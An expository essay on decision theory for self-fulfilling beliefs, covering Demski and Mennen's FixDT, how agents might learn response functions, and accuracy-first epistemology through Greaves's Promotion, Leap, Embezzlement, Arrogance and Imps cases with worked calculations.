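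FixDT and ordinary advice can recommend different choices when other people can tell what the agent believes. Suppose you hide a coin in one of your hands, and your opponent knows how likely you are to choose each hand and guesses the more likely one. If you are certain to use your left hand, you lose. If you give each hand probability 1/2, you win half the time, and no other fixed point does as well. Mennen points out that this explains why a player would want to randomise, which is hard to explain if the outcome depends only on the action she finally takes.

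Mennen also claims that if a player picks her best fixed point and her opponent makes the best response to it, the result will be the Nash equilibrium that is best for her. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. The claim doesn't hold in general if her actions follow her beliefs. Suppose that an honest sale is worth 2 to a seller and 1 to his customer, a dishonest sale is worth 3 to him and −1 to the customer, and both get 0 if there is no sale. Whatever the customer does, cheating earns the seller at least as much as honesty, so ordinary advice is to cheat. A customer who can predict this won't buy, and the seller gets 0. Under FixDT he can believe that he will be honest, which makes him honest, and the customer sees this and buys. He now gets 2, although this isn't a Nash equilibrium, because he would gain by cheating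 a customer who had already decided to buy. He can do even better by being only 51% sure that he will be honest. The customer still gains slightly on average by buying, and the seller's expected utility rises to 2.49.

### Why not choose any profitable belief?

The epistemic part of FixDT never makes Bob or the migraine patient worse off, since the credence that benefits each of them most is a fixed point. Credence 0 would guarantee Alice's promotion, but FixDT restricts her to credence 1/2, which gives her an even chance. She may well ask why she should choose only among fixed points, rather than choosing whichever x makes f(x) best for her.

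Mennen replies that Alice can't choose a credence on those grounds and still have it. Suppose Alice adopts credence 0 because she expects it to bring her the promotion. Then she expects to be promoted, so her real credence is f(0) = 1. Her boss sees that she is confident, and her chance of promotion becomes f(f(0)) = f(1) = 0. If she notices this too, she becomes pessimistic, which improves her chance and gives her a reason to be confident again. Only a credence of 1/2 stays the same when she takes its effect into account.

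This is a good argument about a single person who remembers her reasons and draws the obvious conclusion from them, but it fails if one person chooses the belief and another holds it. Suppose Alice's sister wants her to be promoted, knows about the boss, and persuades Alice that she has no hope. The sister correctly has credence 1 that Alice will be promoted, while Alice wrongly has credence 0. The boss responds to Alice's credence, not her sister's, so the sister's confidence doesn't undermine the plan. The kind of reason Mennen describes for choosing only fixed points therefore doesn't apply to the sister.

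Alice could play both parts herself by paying a hypnotist to make her pessimistic and to erase her memory of the visit. How much she gains depends on how thoroughly she forgets. As a simple model, suppose her credence c ends up as a weighted average of the 0 that she paid for and her actual chance of promotion, 1 − c, with weight k on the chance. Then c = k(1 − c), which gives

c = k/(1 + k), and a chance of promotion of 1/(1 + k).

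If she forgets completely, k is 0 and the promotion is certain. If she retains a quarter of what she knew, her credence is 0.2 and her chance is 0.8. If she remembers everything, both are 1/2, the same as under FixDT. Mennen's reply therefore gets weaker as the believer remembers less of what the chooser knew. Real people are probably somewhere in between, since they often partly remember why they came to believe something.

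A chooser who can avoid fixed points may still have other reasons to want the believer to be accurate. If Alice is convinced that she will be passed over, she might accept a worse job elsewhere before the promotion comes through. Mennen acknowledges this kind of drawback and remarks that the most profitable belief would often be a fixed point anyway, because accurate beliefs are useful. But accuracy is then only one benefit among several, and a chosen credence does not have to be accurate.

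### Learning what responds to belief

So far each agent has known her response function. Demski thinks a satisfactory theory must explain how she could learn it. He is pessimistic about this, but he only sketches his reasons and doesn't claim to prove it impossible.

The patient could easily learn the function by fitting a curve if she could try many credences and see the chance that each produces. But she has only one credence at a time, and she sees only whether her migraine goes away, not the chance that it would. She can adjust her credence if the pill relieves a larger or smaller share of her migraines than she expected. Adjusting this way would bring her closer to the truth about the weather, which doesn't depend on her credence, but each adjustment to her credence about the pill also changes the chance that it works.

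Suppose she begins with credence 0.6, keeps it until she has a good estimate of how often the pill works, adopts that estimate as her new credence, and repeats this. Applying the placebo function over and over gives:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
| Starting at 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 |

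The fixed points 0 and 1 are attracting, which means that a patient whose credence is near one of them moves closer to it as she corrects her errors. The fixed point 1/2 is repelling. A credence of 0.55 produces a chance of about 0.575, so correcting her error moves her further from 1/2. Even if she starts at exactly 1/2, she is unlikely to stay there, because with a true chance of 1/2 the share of successes in 100 migraines will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points. If she adopts that share as her credence, the response function gives a chance even further from 1/2, and correcting toward that chance moves her further in the same direction.

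Someone who corrects her credence in small steps will return to a fixed point where the slope of the response function is below 1 and drift away from one where it is above 1. The placebo function has slope 6x(1 − x), which is 0 at both ends and 3/2 in the middle, so she would return to the ends and drift away from the middle. In Leap the slope is 1 everywhere, so Bob's record never gives him a reason to change his credence. In Promotion the slope is −1. If Alice could apply for many promotions and always replaced her credence with the observed share, she would swing between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. But she would settle at 1/2 if she moved only part of the way toward the observed share each time.

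Demski concludes that agents can plausibly learn attracting fixed points but apparently not repelling ones. This matters because an attracting fixed point can be a bad one. Suppose the chance of relief is instead 1/2 + (2x − 1)³/2. The fixed points are still 0, 1/2 and 1, but now 1/2 attracts and the other two repel. A patient who starts with credence 0.9 finds that the pill works 75.6% of the time. She lowers her credence to 0.756 and finds that the pill now works 56.7% of the time. When she lowers it again to match, the pill works about half the time. Each correction is a reasonable response to the evidence, but the pill would have worked every time if she had been certain of it.

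### A false hypothesis that costs nothing

An agent who isn't sure how the world responds to her can divide her confidence among several hypotheses about the response function. In Demski's version of FixDT, she averages the hypothesized functions, weighted by her confidence in each, and looks for the fixed points of the average. After she sees the outcome, she gives more weight to the hypotheses that had moved her credence toward it.

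Demski describes how a false hypothesis can survive this process. Suppose that the true function has a good fixed point and a bad one, and that a false hypothesis drags every credence halfway to the bad one. For the migraine patient, the bad fixed point is 0, so the false hypothesis is that her chance of relief is always half her credence, x/2. If she gives weight w to the true function, her fixed points solve

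w(3x² − 2x³) + (1 − w)x/2 = x.

One solution is always x = 0. Dividing by x and rearranging shows that any other solution satisfies 4wx² − 6wx + 1 + w = 0. This equation has real solutions only if 36w² ≥ 16w(1 + w), which simplifies to w ≥ 4/5.

| Weight on the true function | Fixed points available to the patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, 0.56, 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0.75 |
| Below 0.8 | 0 |

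A patient who is 75% confident in the true hypothesis therefore has only one fixed point. FixDT requires her to be certain that the pill will fail, and it then fails. Both hypotheses give the pill no chance of working when her credence is 0, so the failure is no evidence for either and her weights stay the same. She could take the pill for the rest of her life and never learn that it would have worked if she had expected it to.

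Starting above the threshold isn't fully safe either. With weight 0.9 on the truth, she adopts credence 0.94. The true function then gives a 98.8% chance of relief and the false one 46.8%. If she updates her weights by conditionalisation and the pill works, the weight on the truth rises to 0.95. If the pill fails, which happens 1.2% of the time, that weight falls to 0.16. The good fixed point then disappears, and she cannot recover it.

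Demski compares this with a known problem in futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by betting markets. Traders bet on how well each policy would turn out if adopted, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast. The market refunds bets on policies that aren't adopted, because nobody can check those forecasts. A rich trader who dislikes a policy can therefore bet heavily that it would be a disaster, stop it from being adopted, and get the money back. In the same way, the false hypothesis about the pill rules out confidence, so its prediction of what confidence would do is never tested. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's scheme, called decision markets, may be the best remedy for the futarchy problem, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

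Ordinary learners have a similar problem, but they can experiment without changing their beliefs first. Someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is terrible won't eat there and find out that she is wrong, unless she goes once as an experiment, still expecting a bad meal. The patient can test confidence only by becoming confident, which would be a mistake on her current view of the pill, so she has to break the epistemic part of the rule to run the experiment. Her best hope is probably indirect evidence from other patients. If they respond to the pill as she does, she could watch patients with various degrees of confidence and fit the curve that she can't trace out by herself.

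A commenter on *FixDT* is more optimistic, sees nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points, and sketches how an agent could learn what it controls. The agent watches two devices, each always in one of two positions. One device responds to the agent's credence and the other is a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which and starts by giving the two possibilities equal weight. For the responsive device, the commenter suggests the response function 1/2 + ∛(2x − 1)/2, which has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1. If the first device has followed the agent's expectations and the second has behaved like a coin, the agent becomes confident that it controls the first. Its available credences about that device then move towards 0 and 1, so it gains full control.

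The sketch works for that function. With weight w on controlling the first device, the agent has a fixed point at x = (1 + w^1.5)/2, which is about 0.68 at the start, when w is 1/2. The device would then take the expected position 85% of the time if the agent controls it and 50% of the time if not, so the agent could tell which is true from a fairly short record.

But the result depends on more than which fixed points are attracting. If the placebo function replaces the comment's function, 0 and 1 are still attracting, but the agent has no fixed point other than 1/2 unless w is above 2/3. An agent that starts with equal weights must therefore adopt credence 1/2 about both devices. Both hypotheses then predict that both devices will behave like fair coins, so the agent never learns anything. The cube-root function avoids this because it is infinitely steep at 1/2, so even a slight suspicion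 of control creates a fixed point other than 1/2. The comment shows that learning is possible for some response functions, but Demski's worry still applies to others that look similar.

### Biasing beliefs toward success

Demski considers a remedy from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain moves the body by predicting its movements. FixDT already shares that idea, but active inference adds that an agent's expectations are skewed toward success. This skew might make good fixed points attracting.

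One way to do this is to build the bias into whatever carries out the agent's predictions. A motor that runs with exactly the probability a robot expects has the same response function as Leap, so every credence is a fixed point and none is attracting. Suppose instead that running is the better action, and that the motor runs with a probability one tenth of the way from the robot's credence x to 1. The response function becomes x + 0.1(1 − x), whose only fixed point, 1, is attracting. Demski objects that the motor must then have information about which action is better built in. A designer who can build such a motor might as well have it choose the best action directly, which is ordinary decision theory carried out by the motor.

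The bias could be in the beliefs instead. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs (too many depositors trying to withdraw their money at once) affect the depositors. The network follows FixDT, so it publishes only forecasts that it expects to be accurate, and if several would be accurate, it publishes the one with the fewest runs. Each week, however, there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers. If each forecast repeats the previous week's total, 100 runs a week grow to about 163 in ten weeks. A forecast of zero would be accurate if the proportion held exactly, but zero is a repelling fixed point, so a single run with some other cause would start the numbers rising again.

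The network's executives then tell the reporters to publish 10% less than their honest forecast. Each week's total is now 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the last, and 100 runs a week fall to about 57 in ten weeks. Demski raises two objections. The published numbers are no longer anyone's probabilities, so it is unclear why they should obey the rules for probabilities. Also, viewers who learn about the policy can scale the forecasts back up, and the runs then grow by 5% a week as before. Demski concludes that biased forecasts will help in some cases and not in others, depending on how the world detects the forecaster's probabilities. The executives are also in the position of Alice's sister. They know the honest figure and want other people to believe a lower one, so they can escape Mennen's argument as long as the viewers don't know what the executives know.

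*Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026) criticises both FixDT and the usual form of active inference. FixDT requires the agent to find every fixed point of all her beliefs before she can do anything, which is an enormous task. Active inference avoids the search by treating a goal as a belief and fixing it at an artificially high credence, but an example about a runner shows what can go wrong. The runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is self-fulfilling and starts at 0.25, so her credence in winning is

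0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

Suppose she now fixes her credence in winning at 0.28. To be consistent, she must raise her credence that she will train to 0.75, which makes her more likely to train. But if she wants to win, she should just train, and the figure of 0.75 only follows from her choice of 0.28. If she had chosen 0.5 instead, even certainty that she would train would not have been enough, and she would have had to convince herself that training works better than it does.

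*Agents as webs of beliefs* proposes pulling the credence in winning gently upward instead of fixing it. The runner's evidence about what training does holds her credences about its effects in place. Her credence that she will train can rise almost to 1, because any value she gives it would make itself accurate. Her credence in winning rises with it to about 0.36, which is accurate. The essay credits the idea to a researcher known as Davidad and describes a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which the pull is arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence.

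A weak pull is enough for the runner because nothing counteracts a slight increase in her willingness to train. The essay acknowledges that an agent of this kind may get stuck at a poor equilibrium when a better one exists, and the migraine patient is an example. If she begins at credence 0 and a pull adds 0.05 to the chance her response function returns, she settles at a credence of about 0.06. Her true chance of relief there is only 0.01, so she is overconfident and still in pain. The pull has to exceed about 0.096 to move her past the middle of the response curve, and a pull that strong could noticeably distort her other beliefs. FixDT would take her straight from 0 to 1, but only if she already knew that 1 was a fixed point.

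## Choosing probabilities for accuracy alone

An agent who follows FixDT may adopt only credences that match the chances they produce, and she chooses whichever of these gets her the most of what she wants. Philosophers have also studied agents who want only accuracy. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he wouldn't mind falling into the chasm, as long as he had expected to fall.

Nobody really chooses their probabilities for accuracy alone, but imagining such a choice is a way to work out what rationality requires of beliefs. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew 2021) describes a theory on which your rational beliefs are those it would be rational to choose if you could pick your beliefs and cared only about their epistemic value. Accuracy-first epistemology adds that epistemic value is accuracy. Because the choice is hypothetical, the theory doesn't require people to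 be able to believe at will.

For beliefs that affect nothing, the theory has the familiar result that one's credence should match the chance. In 2013, Greaves asked what happens if the truth depends on the credence one adopts, or if adopting a credence is evidence about the truth. She derived her answers from three rules, each modelled on a theory of practical decisions.

### Three rules

A credence function assigns a credence to every proposition on which the agent has an opinion. All three rules treat adopting each possible credence function q as an act, and rank these acts by expected accuracy. Let B(q, w) be the total Brier penalty for holding q if the world is in state w, and let p be the agent's credences when she starts choosing. The utility of adopting q is −B(q, w), so the best act has the lowest expected penalty.

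The evidential rule follows Jeffrey. For each q, the agent supposes that she adopts it, asks how likely each state is on that supposition, and averages the penalties with those probabilities as weights:

Σ_w p(w | adopt q) · B(q, w).

It makes no difference why a state is more likely given q. Adopting q might cause the state, or might only be a sign of it.

The causal rule gives credit only for what adopting q brings about. The agent lists causal hypotheses, each of which states how the facts depend on the credences she adopts. For each hypothesis K, she works out the expected penalty of q if K is true, and she then averages over the hypotheses:

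Σ_K p(K) · Σ_w p(w | K and adopt q) · B(q, w).

The weight on K is p(K) for every q, even if adopting some q would be strong evidence for K.

The deliberational rule starts from the causal rule but lets the agent learn from her own deliberation. It derives from work by Brian Skyrms on practical decisions, which Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, develops. The agent repeats the following steps until nothing changes:

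1. She calculates the causal rule's expected penalty for each q, using her current credences in the causal hypotheses.
2. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will adopt the credence functions that do better than average.
3. She treats this as news about herself and revises her credences in the causal hypotheses to fit.

Suppose that she ends up certain that she will adopt a particular function, q*. She can stop there only if the quantity

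Σ_K p(K | adopt q*) · Σ_w p(w | K and adopt q) · B(q, w)

is lowest at q = q*. The weights now take account of what adopting q* shows about the world, but they stay the same while she compares q* with the alternatives.

### When the agent knows how the event responds

In Promotion, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − q if her credence is q, so her expected Brier penalty is

(1 − q)(1 − q)² + q · q² = (1 − q)³ + q³,

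and her expected utility is −(1 − q)³ − q³. The penalty can also be written as 1/4 + 3(q − 1/2)², which is lowest at q = 1/2. In Leap, Bob's chance of success is q, so his expected penalty is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q),

and his expected utility is −q(1 − q). The penalty is zero if q is 0 or 1 and greatest if q is 1/2, so the best credence for Alice is the worst for Bob.

All three rules give these answers. Alice and Bob each know the response function, so they have only one causal hypothesis to consider, and deliberating gives them no reason to doubt it.

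The deliberational rule does not let Bob keep just any credence, even though whichever one he settles on will match his chance. Suppose he is sure that he will adopt 0.6. His expected penalty is then 0.24, but he knows that if he adopted credence 1 instead, his chance would also be 1 and his penalty would be 0, so he has a reason to switch. He would stay at 0.6 only if he assumed, when comparing it with other credences, that his chance would remain 0.6 whichever one he adopted. That assumption is false in Leap.

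The rules are indifferent between the two extremes, whereas FixDT selects credence 1 because Bob wants to reach the other side.

Alice's best credence is also her only fixed point, but this is a coincidence. Suppose that a student's chance of passing an exam is 0.2 + 0.5q, where q is her credence that she will pass. Her only fixed point is 0.4, and her expected penalty works out as 0.2 + 0.1q:

| Credence adopted | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
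|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty in Promotion | 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Expected penalty in Leap | 0 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Expected penalty for the exam | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

Under all three rules, the student should be certain that she will fail. She then has a 20% chance of passing, so her credence doesn't match her chance. But a student with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance, and this outweighs the mismatch.

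The student's case is typical. With any response function f, the expected penalty is (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)), and at a fixed point x it changes with q at the rate

f′(x)(1 − 2x),

where f′(x) is the slope of the response function. It is zero only if x is 1/2 or the slope is zero. At any other fixed point between 0 and 1, the agent can improve her expected accuracy by moving her credence slightly in the direction that makes the outcome more predictable. An agent who aims only at accuracy will therefore often hold credences that she knows to be wrong about the chances.

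### Good news and good effects

The evidential and causal rules differ when a credence is a sign of something it doesn't cause. The standard practical example is Newcomb's puzzle. In Arntzenius's version, Mary may take box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise.

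If Mary takes only box A, it probably contains the $10. Her expected payoff given each choice is 0.9 × $10 = $9 for taking one box and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2 for taking both, so according to evidential decision theory, she should take one. But the predictor has already filled box A or left it empty, and in either case she gets a dollar more by taking both boxes, which is why she should take both according to causal decision theory.

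Greaves's Embezzlement is the same problem with accuracy in place of money. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled funds. The colleague, who is very good at predicting her opinions, had an opportunity to tamper with some files. If he predicted that she would have credence x in his guilt, he randomised the files with chance x, which makes each report in them as likely to be false as true. If he left the files alone, every report is true. Charlie has read n reports from the files, and she must choose a credence in her colleague's guilt and in each report.

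Assume for simplicity that the colleague always predicts correctly. On the supposition that Charlie adopts credence x in his guilt, each report has probability 1 − x/2. That is also her best credence in each report, and it has an expected penalty of (x/2)(1 − x/2), or x(2 − x)/4. Because he is certainly guilty, she also has a penalty of (1 − x)², which equals 1 − x(2 − x). Her total expected penalty under the evidential rule is therefore

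1 + (n − 4) · x(2 − x)/4.

The factor x(2 − x)/4 rises steadily from 0 to 1/4 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the best credence depends on whether n is more or less than 4:

| Credence in guilt | 2 reports | 4 reports | 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If there are more than four reports, the evidential rule requires Charlie to be certain that her colleague is innocent, although she has conclusive proof that he is guilty. She accepts a penalty of 1 for that belief to be exactly right about everything in the files.

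Under the causal rule, she never gives up accuracy about her colleague. He has already randomised the files or left them alone, and nothing she believes now can change that. Her credence in his guilt therefore affects only the penalty (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1.

An argument from Arntzenius favours the causal rule here. Suppose a friend who shares your values and original beliefs has learned something he isn't allowed to reveal, but he can advise you on how to act. You should take his advice. A friend who had looked inside the boxes would advise Mary to take both, whatever he had seen, and she can work this out without asking him. Likewise, a friend who knew what had happened to Charlie's files would tell her to be certain of her colleague's guilt, whether or not the files had been randomised.

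A defender of the evidential rule can reply that its followers end up more accurate. With ten reports, their total penalty is 1, while followers of the causal rule can expect at least 2.5. Causal decision theorists face the same complaint about money in Newcomb's puzzle. Arntzenius answers it by supposing that Mary can see into both boxes before she chooses, and that the predictor still rewards people who take only box A. Someone who leaves behind a dollar he can see will end up richer than Mary, but hardly because he is more rational. Charlie's case is similar, because the colleague chooses whose files to spoil according to what people believe about him.

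However, the causal rule can make Charlie too confident in the reports. If r is her initial credence that the colleague randomised the files, the rule requires a credence of 1 − r/2 in each report, which is 0.8 when r is 0.4. But once she is certain of his guilt, she can infer that he predicted this and randomised the files, so each report has only an even chance of being true. Her credence of 0.8 then has an expected penalty of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 1/2. The deliberational rule corrects this mistake because, as she becomes more confident that she will believe in his guilt, she also becomes more confident that the files are worthless. She settles on credence 1 in his guilt and 1/2 in each report.

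### A belief that is evidence against itself

The same weakness of the causal rule is more serious in Greaves's Arrogance case. Dean wants to know whether he is arrogant. Arrogant people tend not to think that they are, so the more confident he is that he is arrogant, the less likely he is to be so. Suppose the probability that he is arrogant, given that he adopts credence q that he is, is 1 − q. The numbers are the same as in Promotion, but Alice's credence affects her boss's decision, whereas Dean's credence has no effect on his character.

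Under the evidential rule, this difference doesn't matter, and his best credence is 1/2. Under the causal rule, he considers two hypotheses, that he is arrogant and that he is not, and weights them by his initial credence a. His expected penalty for adopting q is then

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q²,

which is lowest at q = a. Whatever he thought at the start, the rule tells him to go on thinking it. If he started at 0.2, he should adopt 0.2, although adopting 0.2 is evidence that he is probably arrogant.

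Arntzenius discusses an example from Andy Egan in which a practical decision has the same instability. Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so the expected utility of pressing is 8.9. But he thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press such a button. The probability that he is one is 0.9 given that he presses it and 0 given that he doesn't. If he becomes certain that he will press, the expected utility of pressing falls to −89. If he then becomes certain that he won't, it rises to 10. He regrets either decision as soon as he takes it into account.

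Under the deliberational rule, Johnny changes his mind gradually. If b is his credence that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9b, and the expected utility of pressing is 10 − 99b. Pressing and not pressing are equally good when b is 10/99, or about 0.10, and his credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 and 9/110, but at the second figure pressing would still have an expected utility of 1, so Johnny would have reason to keep adjusting.) Johnny can stop deliberating when b reaches 10/99, but he hasn't settled on either action.

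Arntzenius calls such an end point a mixed decision and understands it as a set of credences about what one will do. He admits that this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates Johnny's credences about his actions rather than the actions themselves. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that the proposal calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many cases like Johnny's. He tentatively defends an alternative of Joyce's that involves a similar process of deliberation.

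Dean doesn't need a mixed decision. Suppose he initially expects to adopt credence 0.2, which makes him 0.8 confident that he is arrogant. The causal rule then favours adopting 0.8. If he moved straight to 0.8, he would have evidence that he probably isn't arrogant and would want to go back to 0.2. He might instead proceed in rounds, each time shifting a quarter of his confidence about what he will adopt to whichever credence then looks best. The average credence he expects to adopt then goes from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.4625, halving its distance from 1/2 each time. For any opinion about his arrogance, exactly one credence has the lowest expected Brier penalty, so he ends up with a definite credence of 1/2 rather than remaining undecided between two.

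A small change to the example produces a case in which the deliberational rule does permit every credence. Suppose that a gene disposes people to believe that they carry it, and that given that someone adopts credence q in having the gene, the probability that she has it is q. This is Leap without the causation. If she is sure that she will adopt 0.6, she thinks that she has a 0.6 chance of carrying the gene, and no other credence would change that. She can therefore stop at 0.6, or at any other number. Under the evidential rule, she must be certain one way or the other, because people who are certain are always right. The verdicts in all of these cases are:

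| Case | Evidential rule | Causal rule | Deliberational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| The student's exam | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embezzlement, fewer than four reports | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each report | 1 in guilt, 1 − r/2 in each report | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each report |
| Embezzlement, more than four reports | 0 in guilt, 1 in each report | 1 in guilt, 1 − r/2 in each report | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each report |
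| Arrogance | 1/2 | The initial credence | 1/2 |
| The gene | 0 or 1 | The initial credence | Any credence |

When several end points are available, where a person finishes can depend on where she began. Arntzenius also requires an ideally rational person to be at an end point with at least as much utility as any other. This requirement closely resembles the instrumental part of FixDT. If accuracy is the only utility, only the probabilities 0 and 1 would meet it in the gene case.

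### Where the initial credences come from

All three rules use the agent's initial credences, p, to rank the credences she might adopt. Greaves questioned what these initial credences are supposed to be. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take her credence in rain as given because she isn't choosing it, but here the agent is choosing her credences. If p is already a rational response to her evidence, it is unclear why she needs to choose again, and if it isn't, she has little reason to trust its ranking.

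The difficulty arises even for the weather. The Brier score is strictly proper, so if rain doesn't depend on what the walker believes, any probability p has the lowest expected penalty when the expectation is calculated using p. If she sees dark clouds but stubbornly keeps her old credence of 0.4, she will still expect 0.4 to get the lowest penalty, so applying the rules can't correct her.

One solution, which Pettigrew adopts, is to take p to be the credences she had before getting any evidence. He argues that people should use these priors to choose their later credences, and that this leads to conditionalisation. They must then choose the priors by a rule that doesn't require any probabilities. The family of rules he favours generalises one by Leonid Hurwicz, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. For a single proposition, someone who gives at least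 half the weight to the worst result should start with credence 1/2. Someone who gives 70% of the weight to the best result may start with either 0.3 or 0.7. Pettigrew accepts this variety because he thinks rationality permits different attitudes to risk and often permits one person to choose among several priors.

This gives the walker a starting point, but Dean's initial credences must also include a view about which credence he will adopt, since that is evidence about his character. If the average credence he expects to adopt is m, his initial credence that he is arrogant must be 1 − m. Arntzenius discusses a principle due to Bas van Fraassen, which requires a person's present credence to equal the average credence she expects to have later. By that principle, Dean's initial credence must be m. It can be both m and 1 − m only if m is 1/2, and under the causal rule he should then adopt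 1/2 as well. On this view, the causal rule yields a bad credence for Dean only if something was wrong with his initial credences. But van Fraassen's principle is most plausible when later credences come from learning, and Dean is supposed to be choosing his.

Arntzenius himself questions whether an ideally rational person would start with the wrong credences and then correct them. He suggests dropping the deliberation and requiring only that she have credences that deliberation would not change. In Arrogance, only 1/2 meets this requirement, so no starting point is needed. But applying the rule still requires Dean's conditional credences, such as how likely he thinks he is to be arrogant given that he adopts 0.2.

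Dean presumably gets his statistics from observing other people, whose opinions of themselves reflect their vanity or modesty. If he adopts a credence because a calculation favours it, that credence may not reveal much about his character. He would then have no reason to apply the statistics to himself, and the evidential rule, like the causal rule, would return his initial credence. Ellery Eells and others have defended evidential decision theory in practical cases by arguing similarly that someone who knows her own motives learns nothing further from what she does.

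### Judging the belief instead of the choice

Konek and Levinstein get the same formulas for Promotion and Leap and accept them as advice to someone who wants to cause accuracy, but they deny that epistemic rationality requires following them. An agent who cares only about accuracy could also use the causal rule to decide whether to build the Large Hadron Collider or read her sister's diary. Leaving the diary closed may make her less accurate, but it isn't epistemically irrational. Konek and Levinstein think that adopting a credence as a way of getting accuracy is likewise a practical choice, whether good or bad.

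They also doubt that "adopting credence q" is a well-defined act. Suppose two mental processes would give someone the same credences, but other people's behaviour depends on which process she uses. The expected accuracy of adopting those credences then depends on the process, so the rules would have to rank processes rather than credences.

Konek and Levinstein's own test applies to the state of having a credence. A person is epistemically irrational if she prefers another credal state to hers, or should prefer it given her evidence. If Alice knows that her credence is 0.3, she also knows that her chance of promotion is 0.7. Konek and Levinstein say that she should estimate accuracy using the known chance, not her credence. She should therefore regard 0.7 as a more accurate credence than hers, even though adopting it would make it inaccurate. She avoids this problem only if her credence is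 1/2. Bob avoids it whatever his credence is, so all of his options are rational.

For someone who knows her own credences and the response function, the credences that pass this test are exactly the fixed points. Konek and Levinstein therefore arrive at the epistemic part of FixDT by considering accuracy, without Mennen's argument that other credences are impossible to maintain. Their test also gives a sensible answer for the student with the exam, who should have credence 0.4 rather than 0.

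If there is no fixed point, as with the contrary Laila, no credence passes. Konek and Levinstein describe a boss who behaves the same way, promoting Alice if and only if her credence is below 1/2. The evidential and causal rules still recommend a credence of exactly 1/2, because her penalty is (1 − q)² below 1/2 and q² from 1/2 upwards, which reaches its minimum of 1/4 there. But at 1/2 she knows that she won't be promoted. Konek and Levinstein conclude that she is irrational whatever she believes, and they blame the world rather than their theory. They compare her to Betsy, who must choose between two buttons that detect her preferences and always pay more for a button she doesn't prefer.

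Greaves's rules also call strict propriety into question. Bob's credence of 0.6 is coherent and he measures accuracy by the Brier score, yet under all three rules he should switch to 0 or 1. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that propriety can't be a norm of epistemic decision theory, properly understood. They hold that philosophers have conflated two projects under that name. If they are right, the many results in the field that rely on propriety need a new foundation.

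The deliberational rule and Konek and Levinstein's test give the same verdicts on Embezzlement, Arrogance and the gene, where the credences don't affect the facts. They differ on Leap and the exam, because under the deliberational rule the agent still gets credit for making an outcome easier to predict. Greaves thought a variant of the causal rule handled most of her cases well, but she found no version of epistemic decision theory that gave the intuitive verdict on Emily, who can make ten other beliefs accurate by denying that she sees a child.

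## Whether to accept one false belief for many true ones

In a case by Greaves that philosophers usually call Imps, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing on the grass in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. Each of the ten will come out to play in a minute with chance 1 − y/2, where y is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If y is 0, all ten will come out. If y is 1, each has an even chance of coming out. Emily must choose y and, for each of the ten, a credence that the child will come out. She wants the whole set of credences to be as accurate as possible.

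Whatever y she chooses, her best credence in each of the ten is the chance that it produces, 1 − y/2. A credence that matches a chance p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), so each of these ten costs her (y/2)(1 − y/2). The child in front of her is certainly there, so her credence in that child costs (1 − y)². The total is

(1 − y)² + 10(y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 − 2y + y² + 5y − 2.5y² = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

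This rises with y at the rate 3 − 3y, which is positive until y reaches 1. The more Emily believes her eyes, the less accurate she can expect to be overall:

| Credence in the child she sees | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for that credence | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Penalty for the other ten | 0 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| Total | 1 | 1.54 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.50 |

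Greaves calls this offer an epistemic bribe. Konek and Levinstein note that taking it improves accuracy only under some measures, but that for any measure someone could construct a case in which taking a bribe does so. The logarithmic score, for instance, gives an infinite penalty for credence 0 in something true, so Emily would do worse by completely ruling out that the child is there. She would still do best with a credence of about 0.06 that the child is there, for a total penalty of 4.2 instead of the 6.9 she would get by being certain of it.

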